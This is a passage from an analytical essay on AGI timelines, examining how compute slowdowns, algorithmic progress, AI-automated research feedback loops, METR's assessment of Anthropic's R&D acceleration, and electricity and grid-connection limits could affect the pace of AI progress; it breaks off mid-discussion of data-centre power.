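
Forecasters have tended to change their minds together. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026), which follows well-known forecasters, found that they moved towards earlier dates in 2023 and 2024 and towards later ones in 2025. Everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. Much of this is reasonable, since new evidence should affect everybody. But when several forecasters change their minds because of the same METR chart, their new forecasts are not separate pieces of evidence.

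Forecasters also influence one another. Lifland once gave early forecasts less weight because he thought people drawn to AI and AI safety were more likely to make them. He later moved his own median from 2038 to 2035, partly, he thinks, because he was spending a lot of time with such people. In February 2025 Kokotajlo moved his to a later date after hearing an argument Lifland had helped develop. Their medians were 31 years apart in 2021 and three years apart by April 2025. Their forecasts may have become more accurate, but the gap would also have narrowed if they had simply persuaded each other.

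Forecasters, evaluators and AI company insiders move in a small social circle. Cotra now works at METR, whose report changed many minds in November, and is married to Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member who warned that month of a possible catastrophe within six months. Mother Jones also notes that METR has acknowledged strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies. METR takes no money from those companies, and friendship doesn't make an estimate wrong, but these ties make agreement between a laboratory and its outside evaluators less independent than it looks.

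The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports that forecasts from the industry members of its panel did not differ systematically from those of computer scientists, economists or policy professionals. Working in the industry does not by itself seem to lead people to predict early dates, although industry members of a forecasting panel may be more cautious than the staff of a company founded to build powerful AI.

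Superforecasters earned their reputation on political questions that resolve within months or a few years, which may be weak evidence of their skill at predicting a new technology decades ahead. According to a reply in the discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030*, their forecasts of AI compute in 2022 were very wrong. They are less likely than AI researchers to have chosen their field because they believed in AGI, but may also be slower to notice when a trend in AI has changed.

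## How much a slowdown in compute would slow AI

Many forecasts that AGI is only a few years away extend trends from a period when compute was growing several-fold a year. If a shortage of electricity, chips or money slowed that growth, AI progress would probably slow too, but by how much is unclear from the shortage alone. If delays to new data centres halved the growth rate of compute, the rate of AI progress might also halve. It might hardly change if better algorithms made up for the missing chips, or progress might nearly stop if the abilities AI still lacks appear only in much larger training runs. Anyone who argues that a bottleneck will delay AGI therefore needs an estimate of how AI's capabilities depend on compute.

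### From compute to time horizon

The most explicit estimate comes from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025). It is based on two trends up to 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and OpenAI's compute for training and experiments had grown at a steady rate.

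Their model links the time horizon to effective compute, which is training compute (C) multiplied by algorithmic efficiency (A):

horizon = k × (A × C)^γ

Here k and γ are constants. This is a power function, so multiplying effective compute by ten always multiplies the horizon by the same factor. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45, which makes that factor about 2.8. They infer the power function from the historical record, because it is the kind of relationship that turns steady growth in effective compute into steady growth in the horizon. The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its parts (measured in logarithms), so:

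growth rate of horizon = γ × (growth rate of A + growth rate of C)

Better algorithms come from experiments, and each improvement makes the next one harder to find. If E is experimental compute, then:

growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β

The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If experimental compute, E, stays fixed while A rises, the fraction shrinks and algorithmic progress slows. Progress holds steady only if E keeps growing, and its rate then settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. An estimate for OpenAI puts λ/β at about 0.95, so algorithms improve almost as fast as experimental compute grows.

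Whitfill and colleagues also assume that companies divide their compute between training and experiments in stable proportions. Both kinds then grow at the same rate, g, and the equations combine into:

growth rate of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

In this model, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to g, the growth rate of compute. If compute growth halves, the horizon takes twice as long to double. The model assumes that a shortage of compute both holds back training runs and slows the search for better algorithms.

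### How long the delays could be

A working month is about 167 hours, so an AI that can do 16-hour tasks needs log₂(167 / 16) ≈ 3.4 doublings in task length to reach month-long tasks. At seven months per doubling, that takes about two years. If compute growth halves at the start, each doubling takes 14 months and the total is about four years. If compute growth halves after the first year, half the doublings have already happened at the old pace, and the total is about three years.

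Whitfill and colleagues based their projections on OpenAI's spending plans, as reported by The Information. Under those plans, OpenAI's compute would grow at roughly its old rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI would then reach a 50% success rate on one-month tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. The tasks AI can complete at that rate are shorter, so more of the growth to one-month tasks has to happen after the slowdown begins. The longer delay matters more for many jobs, since METR (2026) notes that some tasks are worth automating only if AI succeeds at least 98% of the time.

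These dates already look too late. In January, METR estimated that the doubling time since 2023 was about 131 days. At that pace, AI would go from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in early 2026 to 167 hours by mid-2027, before the slowdown in OpenAI's plans begins. A slowdown in 2028 would then delay only progress to longer tasks or higher reliability.

The faster pace also conflicts with the model's assumption that the horizon has grown at a constant rate. METR's doubling time for the whole period since 2019 is longer, at about 196 days, so growth has sped up. Unless compute growth sped up as well, something else must have contributed to the speedup.

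### How good the evidence is

Whitfill and colleagues tested the link between training compute and the horizon by comparing models within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute, so comparing them isolates the effect of compute. On logarithmic scales, the results lay close to straight lines with similar slopes over a roughly 10,000-fold range of training compute. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within each combination of family and benchmark, and 95% after correcting for how well developers had balanced model size against training data.

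The fit is good, but it is based on only 30 data points from two model families. Most of the horizons are estimates from benchmark scores, and the direct measurements of the Llama models were less careful than METR's usual ones. The lines also flatten slightly at the top. If the flattening is real, each increase in compute helps large models less than it helped small ones, and the projected delay for one-week tasks grows from two years to seven.

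The Epoch Capabilities Index provides similar evidence. Figures in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) imply that ten times as much training compute, with the same algorithms, adds about 15 points to a model's score, three-quarters of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Each tenfold increase adds about the same number of points, so halving compute growth would halve the yearly gain from compute. But data on the training compute of models since 2024 are scarce.

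Neither comparison tests the more important assumption, that algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute. If algorithms instead improved 3.5-fold a year regardless of compute, and training compute had been growing fourfold a year, halving compute growth would cut the horizon's growth rate by only about a quarter. The AI in the example would then reach month-long tasks in about two years and eight months instead of four years, so about two-thirds of the delay comes from assuming that algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute. The 3.5-fold figure, Whitfill and colleagues' own estimate, is very uncertain, with a 95% range from about twofold to 37-fold.

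They also left researchers out of the main model. When they added human researchers in a rough calculation, halving compute growth cut the horizon's growth by 45% instead of 50%. But they assumed staff numbers grow 1.6-fold a year, while Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of two- to threefold for leading companies. Faster staff growth would make progress depend less on compute. If AI agents can do researchers' work, research labour could grow faster than any company can hire. The main model assumes this does not happen, so it cannot show that a compute shortage would stop AI from speeding up its own development.

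A company short of compute could also shift some of it from experiments to training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute went to final training runs and the rest to experiments. With the same split, a company with 100 units of compute would use 10 for its final training run and 90 for experiments. It could double the training run by moving 10 units, a ninth of its experimental compute. With γ at 0.45, this would lengthen the horizon by 37%, or about three months' progress at the old pace. Moving 40 units would gain about seven months but leave the company with little more than half its experimental compute. Shifting compute this way could help a company through a brief shortage but would help much less in a long one.

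METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress recently doubled, which provides a rough test of whether compute determines that pace. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the doubling.

Experimental compute may have caused part of Anthropic's acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more compute to test their ideas. Counting that compute lowers AI's share of the acceleration from METR's estimate of 80% to less than half. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling labour alone speeds progress up by 46%, while doubling both doubles it.

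The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, puts it at 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. The finding is still evidence that growth in training compute is an incomplete guide to progress, though total research compute may be a better guide.

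### Some better algorithms help only at large scale

Compute may also matter to algorithmic progress because some improvements are worth much more in large training runs. An influential estimate held that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which improvements were responsible by removing features from a small modern model and measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same performance. Most features improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together with the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, the features made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, but the improvements partly overlap.

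Much of the missing gain appeared when Gundlach and colleagues trained models of different sizes. To reach a modest level of performance, the LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the transformer. To reach a more demanding level, it needed 29 times as much. By extending this pattern to the compute levels of 2023, they could account for most of the historical gain:

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

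The transformer accounts for a factor of 352, and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data accounts for a factor of 3.7. Both gains depend on scale, and together they make up 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. Other improvements account for the remaining factor of 2.6. At a very small scale, the same decade of discoveries might have been worth only a factor of 20, less than the 32-fold gain expected from better chips.

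If this is right, some of what forecasters count as algorithmic progress would stop when compute stopped growing, even if researchers kept having good ideas. Researchers might also miss valuable ideas because they lacked the compute to test them at the scale where the benefits appear.

The result also makes past rates of algorithmic progress a poor guide to future ones. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger transformers with a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only part of the network for each piece of text. Their efficiency advantage over an LSTM, an older design, grows by about 63% a year, but their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two. A forecaster who measures from the LSTM could therefore predict rapid progress that gives today's developers nothing new.

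These experiments used models with at most 29 million weights, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the results to training runs many thousands of times larger. Their total is still 6.5 times too small to explain the original estimate. They did not test better training data, and they left out reinforcement learning and everything invented after 2023.

There is also evidence that algorithms can improve a great deal without more scale. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. The target stayed the same, and GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the switch from LSTMs to transformers cannot explain the drop. Better data may explain part of it. A compute slowdown would probably prevent some algorithmic progress, but the GPT-2 result is a good reason to doubt that it would prevent nearly all of it.

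### Why past growth does not show when it will end

Compute cannot grow several-fold a year for ever, because the cost would eventually exceed the output of the whole economy. Growth that runs into a limit often follows an S-curve. It looks exponential at first, begins to slow at an inflection point halfway up, and levels off near a ceiling. A simple version is:

S-curve = x / (1 + x / K)

Here x is the value that exponential growth would have reached, and K is the ceiling. While x is much smaller than K, the bottom of the fraction is close to 1, so the S-curve is almost equal to x. The table starts with one-hour tasks and compares exponential growth with two S-curves. The first column gives the number of doublings on the exponential curve, and the others give the task length in hours.

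| Doublings | Exponential | S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours | S-curve with a ceiling of 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 | 64 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 250 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 929 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 2,906 |

After six doublings the three curves are almost the same. After ten, the lower S-curve is about halfway to its ceiling, yet it differs from the exponential by only a factor of two. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 was much wider than that, from 5 to 66 hours. Telling the curves apart would require results from several later models.

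Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's results for 15 leading models released up to November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, which suggested that progress might soon level off. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. OpenAI's o3, released that April, had a time horizon of about 110 minutes according to Kwa and colleagues, so the fitted curve implied a ceiling of very roughly four hours. Claude Opus 4.6, which was not in the data, later reached about 12 hours, and even the low end of METR's range for it was above four hours.

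Ge and colleagues offered the curve to show that the data could not rule out either shape, and they were right about that. They did not mean it as a forecast. METR's method does not assume exponential growth either, since, as Fithian points out, it estimates horizons without using the models' release dates. The exponential is a pattern in the results, and nothing in the method guarantees that it will continue.

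Ge and colleagues also suggest that the exponential may consist of several S-curves. Their second model multiplies two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for the ability to reason step by step. The basic model's curve began to slow in late 2024, but the rise of reasoning kept overall growth fast. They put the inflection point for reasoning in June 2026. In November, Kinniment and colleagues still found some abilities growing exponentially, though an S-curve can keep rising long after its inflection point. If Ge and colleagues are right, rapid growth will last only as long as developers keep finding new methods, and past results can't show whether they will.

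Estimating when growth will end therefore requires evidence about the limits themselves, such as how much electricity or how many chips companies can obtain. Even a rough estimate of a limit can be useful when growth is fast, because a limit ten times higher delays the levelling-off by only 3.3 doublings, or just under two years if each doubling takes seven months.

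## Whether AI that does AI research can get round the limits

A company that could not get more chips might still make progress if AI took over the search for better algorithms. It could run thousands of AI researchers, use their discoveries to train a better model on the chips it already had, and then use that model as a better researcher. How far this could go depends on how much each round of improvement adds to the next.

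The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that progress could slow even if AI did all the research, either because each discovery makes the next one harder to find or because research needs something that AI cannot supply. They work out the conditions for self-sustaining acceleration, which is AI progress that keeps speeding up even if human labour and compute stop growing.

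### How strong the feedback loop has to be

Their model is built from elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1%. If a laboratory hires 1% more chemists and makes 0.5% more discoveries, the elasticity is 0.5. Acceleration sustains itself when the product of three of these exceeds one:

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

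The return to research is how much algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%, allowing for ideas getting harder to find. When progress is steady, it equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The middle term is how much more research a company gets done when its AI improves, and the last is how much its AI improves when its algorithms become more efficient.

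The three terms multiply because a gain has to pass through all three steps to produce further gains. Better algorithms make a better model, and a better model does more research, but researchers have already used up some of the easier ideas. If the product is exactly one, the extra research effort offsets the harder search, and algorithms keep improving at a steady exponential rate. If it is below one, progress slows unless the company adds staff or chips. If it is above one, progress speeds up without them, as long as the elasticities stay that high.

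Most technologies, such as tractors, do not help engineers design the next version. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research effort.

### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues put rough numbers into the formula, using public data. They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency, staff and experimental compute have all roughly tripled each year. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and set the last term at 6.5. That figure comes from the effect of extra training compute, so it assumes that better algorithms help just as much. The remaining term then has to satisfy:

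1 × response of research effort × 6.5 > 1

response of research effort > 1 / 6.5 ≈ 0.15

A model one ECI point better than its predecessor would therefore have to make a company's research 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so that upgrade would have had to raise Anthropic's research productivity by 15%.

The actual effect seems to have been smaller. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not established that AI made engineers faster at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since estimated that Claude makes them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that comes to:

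ln(4) / 16 ≈ 0.09, or 9% per point

Suppose Anthropic's algorithms became ten times as efficient while its staff and chips stayed the same. With a return to research of 1, the company would need ten times as much research effort to keep up its pace. The better algorithms would add about 15 ECI points. In the past, research effort rose fourfold for every 16 points, and at that rate it would rise by a factor of about 3.7. Because that is less than the tenfold increase needed, progress would slow down even though AI would be doing most of the work.

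The gap between 9% and 15% is small compared with the uncertainty in both numbers. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high, and labour is only one part of research. In the formula Tadepalli used for Anthropic, a fourfold gain in labour with no extra compute speeds up software progress about 2.1 times, or roughly 5% per point. But Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, counting every stage of development. This would raise the return to research to about 2.1 and lower the threshold from 15% to 7%, so 9% would be enough.

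The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the effect has probably been rising. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In July OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. So the calculation is better evidence that the loop was too weak in the past than that it is too weak now.

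### Where the loop could weaken

AI is unlikely to speed up every part of AI research equally. Suppose a training run uses 100 units of compute, divided equally between two necessary processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient would cut the total to 55 units, and even infinite efficiency would cut it only to 50. Progress would be rapid for a while and then stall, a pattern that Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Some improvements also have a low limit. Code that already gets 50% of the possible performance out of a chip can become at most twice as fast.

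METR researchers saw something like this when they asked agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. People who work on NanoGPT estimate that human labour costs about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, and returns to human labour fell much more slowly than returns to the agents' work. The agents' results came from a single run, so they show only that such a plateau can happen.

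Human labour remains a bottleneck if agents can write and run experiments but cannot judge which ones are worth running. Anthropic has compared its models' decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the researchers half the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. This suggests that judgement is improving too, though the lead is narrow and comes from one company's test.

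Data could also hold back the loop. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, such as better filtering of training text and better problems for reinforcement learning. Developers seem able to gain from filtering only once. AI could probably help produce new reinforcement learning problems, though this is easiest where a program can score the answers.

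### Whether extra researchers can replace compute

Compute for experiments is the most debated bottleneck. Many automated AI researchers might need less of it, because they could choose experiments more carefully and test ideas on small models. But if only a large experiment can show whether an idea works, most of those researchers would have to wait for chips.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily labour can replace compute. They used the elasticity of substitution, σ, which Jones and Tonetti apply to tasks in the whole economy. Suppose labour and compute start out equally important, and a company then gets 100 times as much research labour but no more compute. Total research effort rises about 35-fold if σ is 2.6, tenfold if σ is 1, twofold if σ is 0.5, and not at all if σ is 0.

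If σ is below 1, fixed compute caps research effort, however many AI researchers a company runs. Explosive progress would then require each discovery to make the next one easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have produced explosive progress without AI.

One study used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily AI companies can replace labour with compute. A company that can do this easily should buy much more compute per employee when compute becomes cheap relative to wages. Compute became much cheaper and the companies bought far more of it per employee, which gave an estimated elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58.

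But perhaps only experiments close in size to the leading models matter. The leading models grew so quickly that the cost of each such experiment rose faster than wages, even though compute was getting cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted large experiments instead of raw compute, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero implies that extra researchers would achieve nothing without more large experiments.

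The data cannot show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. The more recent estimate for OpenAI in 2024 is about nine times as much for experiments as for final training runs. The size of the ratio would not matter if it were constant, but assuming a constant ratio also means assuming that every company could always run the same number of large experiments. That partly builds the second result into the data, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that it could make the estimate badly wrong.

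The higher estimate is fragile too. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently. They describe the two results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the crucial value of 1, so it implies a ceiling.

An experiment would be more informative. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies randomly vary how much labour and compute each research team gets. A cheaper option they suggest is to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice as much of either.

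A shortage of training compute could also weaken the loop, because some algorithms pay off only in large training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, in which A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing. They also give a good reason to doubt that AI research would get stuck this way. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because companies kept building larger ones. An AI told to make progress on a fixed number of chips could look for algorithms that work well at a smaller scale, as university laboratories do now.

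### What METR found inside Anthropic

The most direct evidence about the loop comes from METR's study of Anthropic, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and figures on staff and code. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. In return, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that mattered most to METR's conclusions.

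METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because METR also counted newer models that Anthropic has not released.

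Training compute did not start growing faster, so something else must explain the change. Suppose compute and better methods had each contributed half of the earlier progress. If total progress doubled while compute's contribution stayed the same, better methods must now contribute three times as much as before. METR had expected diminishing returns to make such a jump difficult.

METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but considers that number very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Employees said AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

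The employees' own estimates were much higher. The Indian Express reported that, in informal Slack polls, those with access to the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor.

METR has good reasons to be cautious about such answers. In a survey of technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but said the value of their work had risen only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew of earlier gaps between perceived and actual speed, gave the lowest estimates of any group. In a progress report on its randomised trials, METR (2026) explains that AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced programmers down, while newer ones seem to speed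 them up. The trials probably understate this speedup, because some programmers now refuse to take part or keep some of their work out of the trial.

The amount of code written may also indicate how much AI speeds up research. In a July note, Kwa (2026) argues that the eightfold rise in code at Anthropic implies that coding agents more than double what each researcher gets done. Every standard economic model Kwa tried gave this result, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree, and AI-written code could well be less concise.

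### Objections to the METR study

METR lists several reasons why its estimate might be too high. METR may have given too little weight to research advances that had nothing to do with AI. The index favours tasks with easily checked answers, and Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make ordinary progress look fast. The estimate could also be too low, since some growth rates had risen again recently and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects.

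The shift to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, may explain part of the acceleration. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of the four measures it examined, and that separate trends for reasoning models and other models fitted the data best. Scores for reasoning models rose two to three times as fast as scores for other models. METR's comparison period began in March 2024, before companies released reasoning models, so its earlier growth rate covers both types. The shift can't explain all of the acceleration, because reasoning models were already common well before October 2025.

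The redactions are the most serious weakness. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. McCandlish defended them in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could become "a roadmap for others to go faster".

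Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and a finding that its research had doubled in speed could appeal to investors. METR takes no payment from AI companies but uses their models for free, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. However, METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates" the acceleration, whereas a company trying to exaggerate the effect would have overstated it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

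METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, training compute or experimental compute that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. thezvi complains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind METR's conclusion. Twelve months is also too short to tell us much about limits from power stations or chip factories, which take years to build.

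### Why faster progress might not sustain itself

If a company gave every researcher an assistant that doubled their output but never improved, the company's progress would speed up at once, then gradually slow as ideas got harder to find. An evaluator who compared the year before with the year after would measure a large acceleration, but it would not be self-sustaining.

To rule this out at Anthropic, METR would have to see progress keep speeding up while the company's staff and compute stayed the same, but companies do not run that experiment. Anthropic's training compute kept growing, even if it did not grow faster than before, and Tadepalli argues that extra compute for experiments explains a good deal of the acceleration. METR measured how much Anthropic's pace had changed, whereas Cunningham and colleagues estimated whether AI alone could keep raising that pace.

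The two results are therefore compatible, since AI could have doubled Anthropic's pace even with a loop that was still below the threshold. However, Cunningham and colleagues estimated the return to research from a period of steady progress, and if METR is right, Anthropic is no longer in such a period. They say their method would stop working in that case, so their threshold may not apply to Anthropic today.

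The polls give a rough idea of what crossing the threshold might look like. The 12-fold gain that employees reported was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. At 15% per point, research productivity should double in about four and a half ECI points. If the newer model was less than four and a half points ahead of Mythos 5 and the employees were right, the loop was above the threshold. Neither is safe to assume, particularly since an employee's productivity is only one part of a company's research.

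Agreement between the two works is also less impressive because the groups that wrote them are connected. Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill both work at METR, which helped to pay for the economic model.

Progress could keep speeding up for some time even with a loop below the threshold, because better models bring in money that buys more compute. Cunningham and colleagues left this effect out of their calculation, partly because it works more slowly. This kind of acceleration would not get round a shortage of electricity or chips, since it would depend on getting more of both.

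### What faster progress on checkable tasks means for AGI

The loop only requires AI to get better at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities this takes from the broad ones that make AI useful across the economy. Better algorithms might produce rapid gains in coding and mathematics, where results are easy to check, without speeding up progress in other work, which a lack of suitable data would hold back.

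METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks, and METR is less sure how far it extends to broader ones. The result makes an early date for AGI more likely, because Anthropic will sooner reach whatever its present methods can achieve. But it is not a reason to halve estimates of the time left, because doubling the yearly gain on checkable tasks does not bring a model twice as close to learning a video editor's job over several months.

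A narrow acceleration could become a broad one if AI systems doing research discovered the methods that models now lack. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system aiming only for higher benchmark scores might find an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps updating a model's weights while the model is in use. That would solve much of the problem of continual learning, which is perhaps the largest gap between today's models and AGI.

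The same gap might keep AI agents from discovering a new way to learn, which probably takes a taste in choosing problems that is hard to check and therefore hard to train. If agents lack that taste, they could make existing methods much more efficient without finding a better one, and the gains would mostly go into making AI better at programming and mathematics.

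## Electricity, grid connections and local opposition

Better algorithms let a company do more with its chips, but the chips still need electricity. The world can probably supply enough. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, projects in *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) that data centres will use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 485 in 2025. That would be around 3% of the world's electricity, and data centres built for AI would use about half of that amount. The share is much larger in the United States. *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), from the power industry research institute EPRI, projects that data centres will use 9–17% of US electricity by 2030, compared with 4–5% today.

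The harder problem is getting a very large amount of power to one place within a year or two.

### How a data centre gets its power

Power stations generate electricity, and high-voltage transmission lines carry it across the country. Near the data centre, transformers lower the voltage to a level the site can use. Before any of this can happen, the developer applies to the grid operator, which studies whether the local grid can carry the extra load and what it would have to upgrade. Applicants wait in a connection queue while the operator does these studies and any building work that follows. The IEA gives these typical times:

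| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Building the data centre | 1–2 years |
| Getting a transformer | 2–3 years |
| Getting a gas turbine | about 5 years |
| Getting a grid connection | up to 5–10 years in many places |

Other estimates are similar. BIC Magazine's *Navigating the $150B power boom and reality gap*, which draws on the consultancy MSI Economics, reports waits of up to 128 weeks for large transformers and five to seven years for the biggest turbines. TechRadar's *European data center builders could be waiting six years to get connected* reports that large data centres in Europe wait an average of 6.1 years for a grid connection. That figure comes from AVK, which sells power equipment to data centres and so benefits if they decide not to wait for the grid.

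The queues are long partly because many applicants will never build. In Texas, requests from large users of electricity, mostly data centres, rose from 63 gigawatts (GW) in December 2024 to more than 230 GW in January 2026. The whole state has never used more than 85 GW at once. Utilities are trying to drive out speculative applicants by asking for money up front. From January, Virginia will require 14-year commitments and collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt, according to Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026). A one-gigawatt project could therefore have to put up $1.5 billion.

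### Gas turbines as a way round the queue

A developer who can't wait for a grid connection can generate power on site, usually by burning natural gas. Elon Musk's AI company ran its first large data centre, in Tennessee, on more than 400 megawatts of turbines and removed some of them once a grid connection was ready. For Colossus 2, its second site in Memphis, it put the turbines just across the state border in Mississippi. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) suggests that the company may have done this to get approval faster. Anthropic is spending $3.4 billion on turbines for its own sites.

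On-site power is expensive because turbines break down and need maintenance. A single turbine is available only 85–95% of the time, while data centre operators aim for at least 99.999%. The IEA calculates that a one-gigawatt data centre therefore needs 1.3–1.7 GW of turbines. It also needs batteries, since the power drawn by a group of AI chips can rise from 6 MW to 30 MW in a quarter of a second and a turbine takes minutes to start up.

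With less reliable turbines, the electricity costs about $200 per megawatt-hour. Large industrial customers in the cheapest states pay the grid about $60. For a one-gigawatt data centre running at 70% of capacity, the difference comes to:

1,000 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.7 × $140 ≈ $860 million a year

That is a lot of money for electricity but only about 2% of the $40–50 billion it costs to build and equip such a site. The site's owner would lose far more by leaving the chips idle for a year.

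This arithmetic helps explain why analysts disagree. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats electricity as the tightest constraint on American computing capacity. In an essay listed in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, Anson Ho and colleagues argue that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. If money can buy power quickly, Ho and colleagues are right, because AI companies can outbid almost anyone.

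Developers' spending has so far produced little on-site power. The IEA used satellite images to track 50 GW of proposed on-site plants and found that construction had not begun on 75% of that capacity as of February 2026. Turbine makers can produce 50–60 GW a year worldwide, and developers must compete with utilities for that supply. Developers are trying alternatives such as fuel cells, but the IEA expects on-site gas to meet only 6–13% of the growth in US data-centre capacity by 2030. It says developers who order turbines now may not get power sooner than those who wait for a grid connection.

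### From gigawatts to chips

A gigawatt is 1,000 MW, somewhat more than the city of San Diego uses on average. Colossus 2 gives an idea of how many chips this can run. A company filing cited by Epoch AI describes an expansion of at least 220,000 Nvidia GB300 processors and just over 400 MW:

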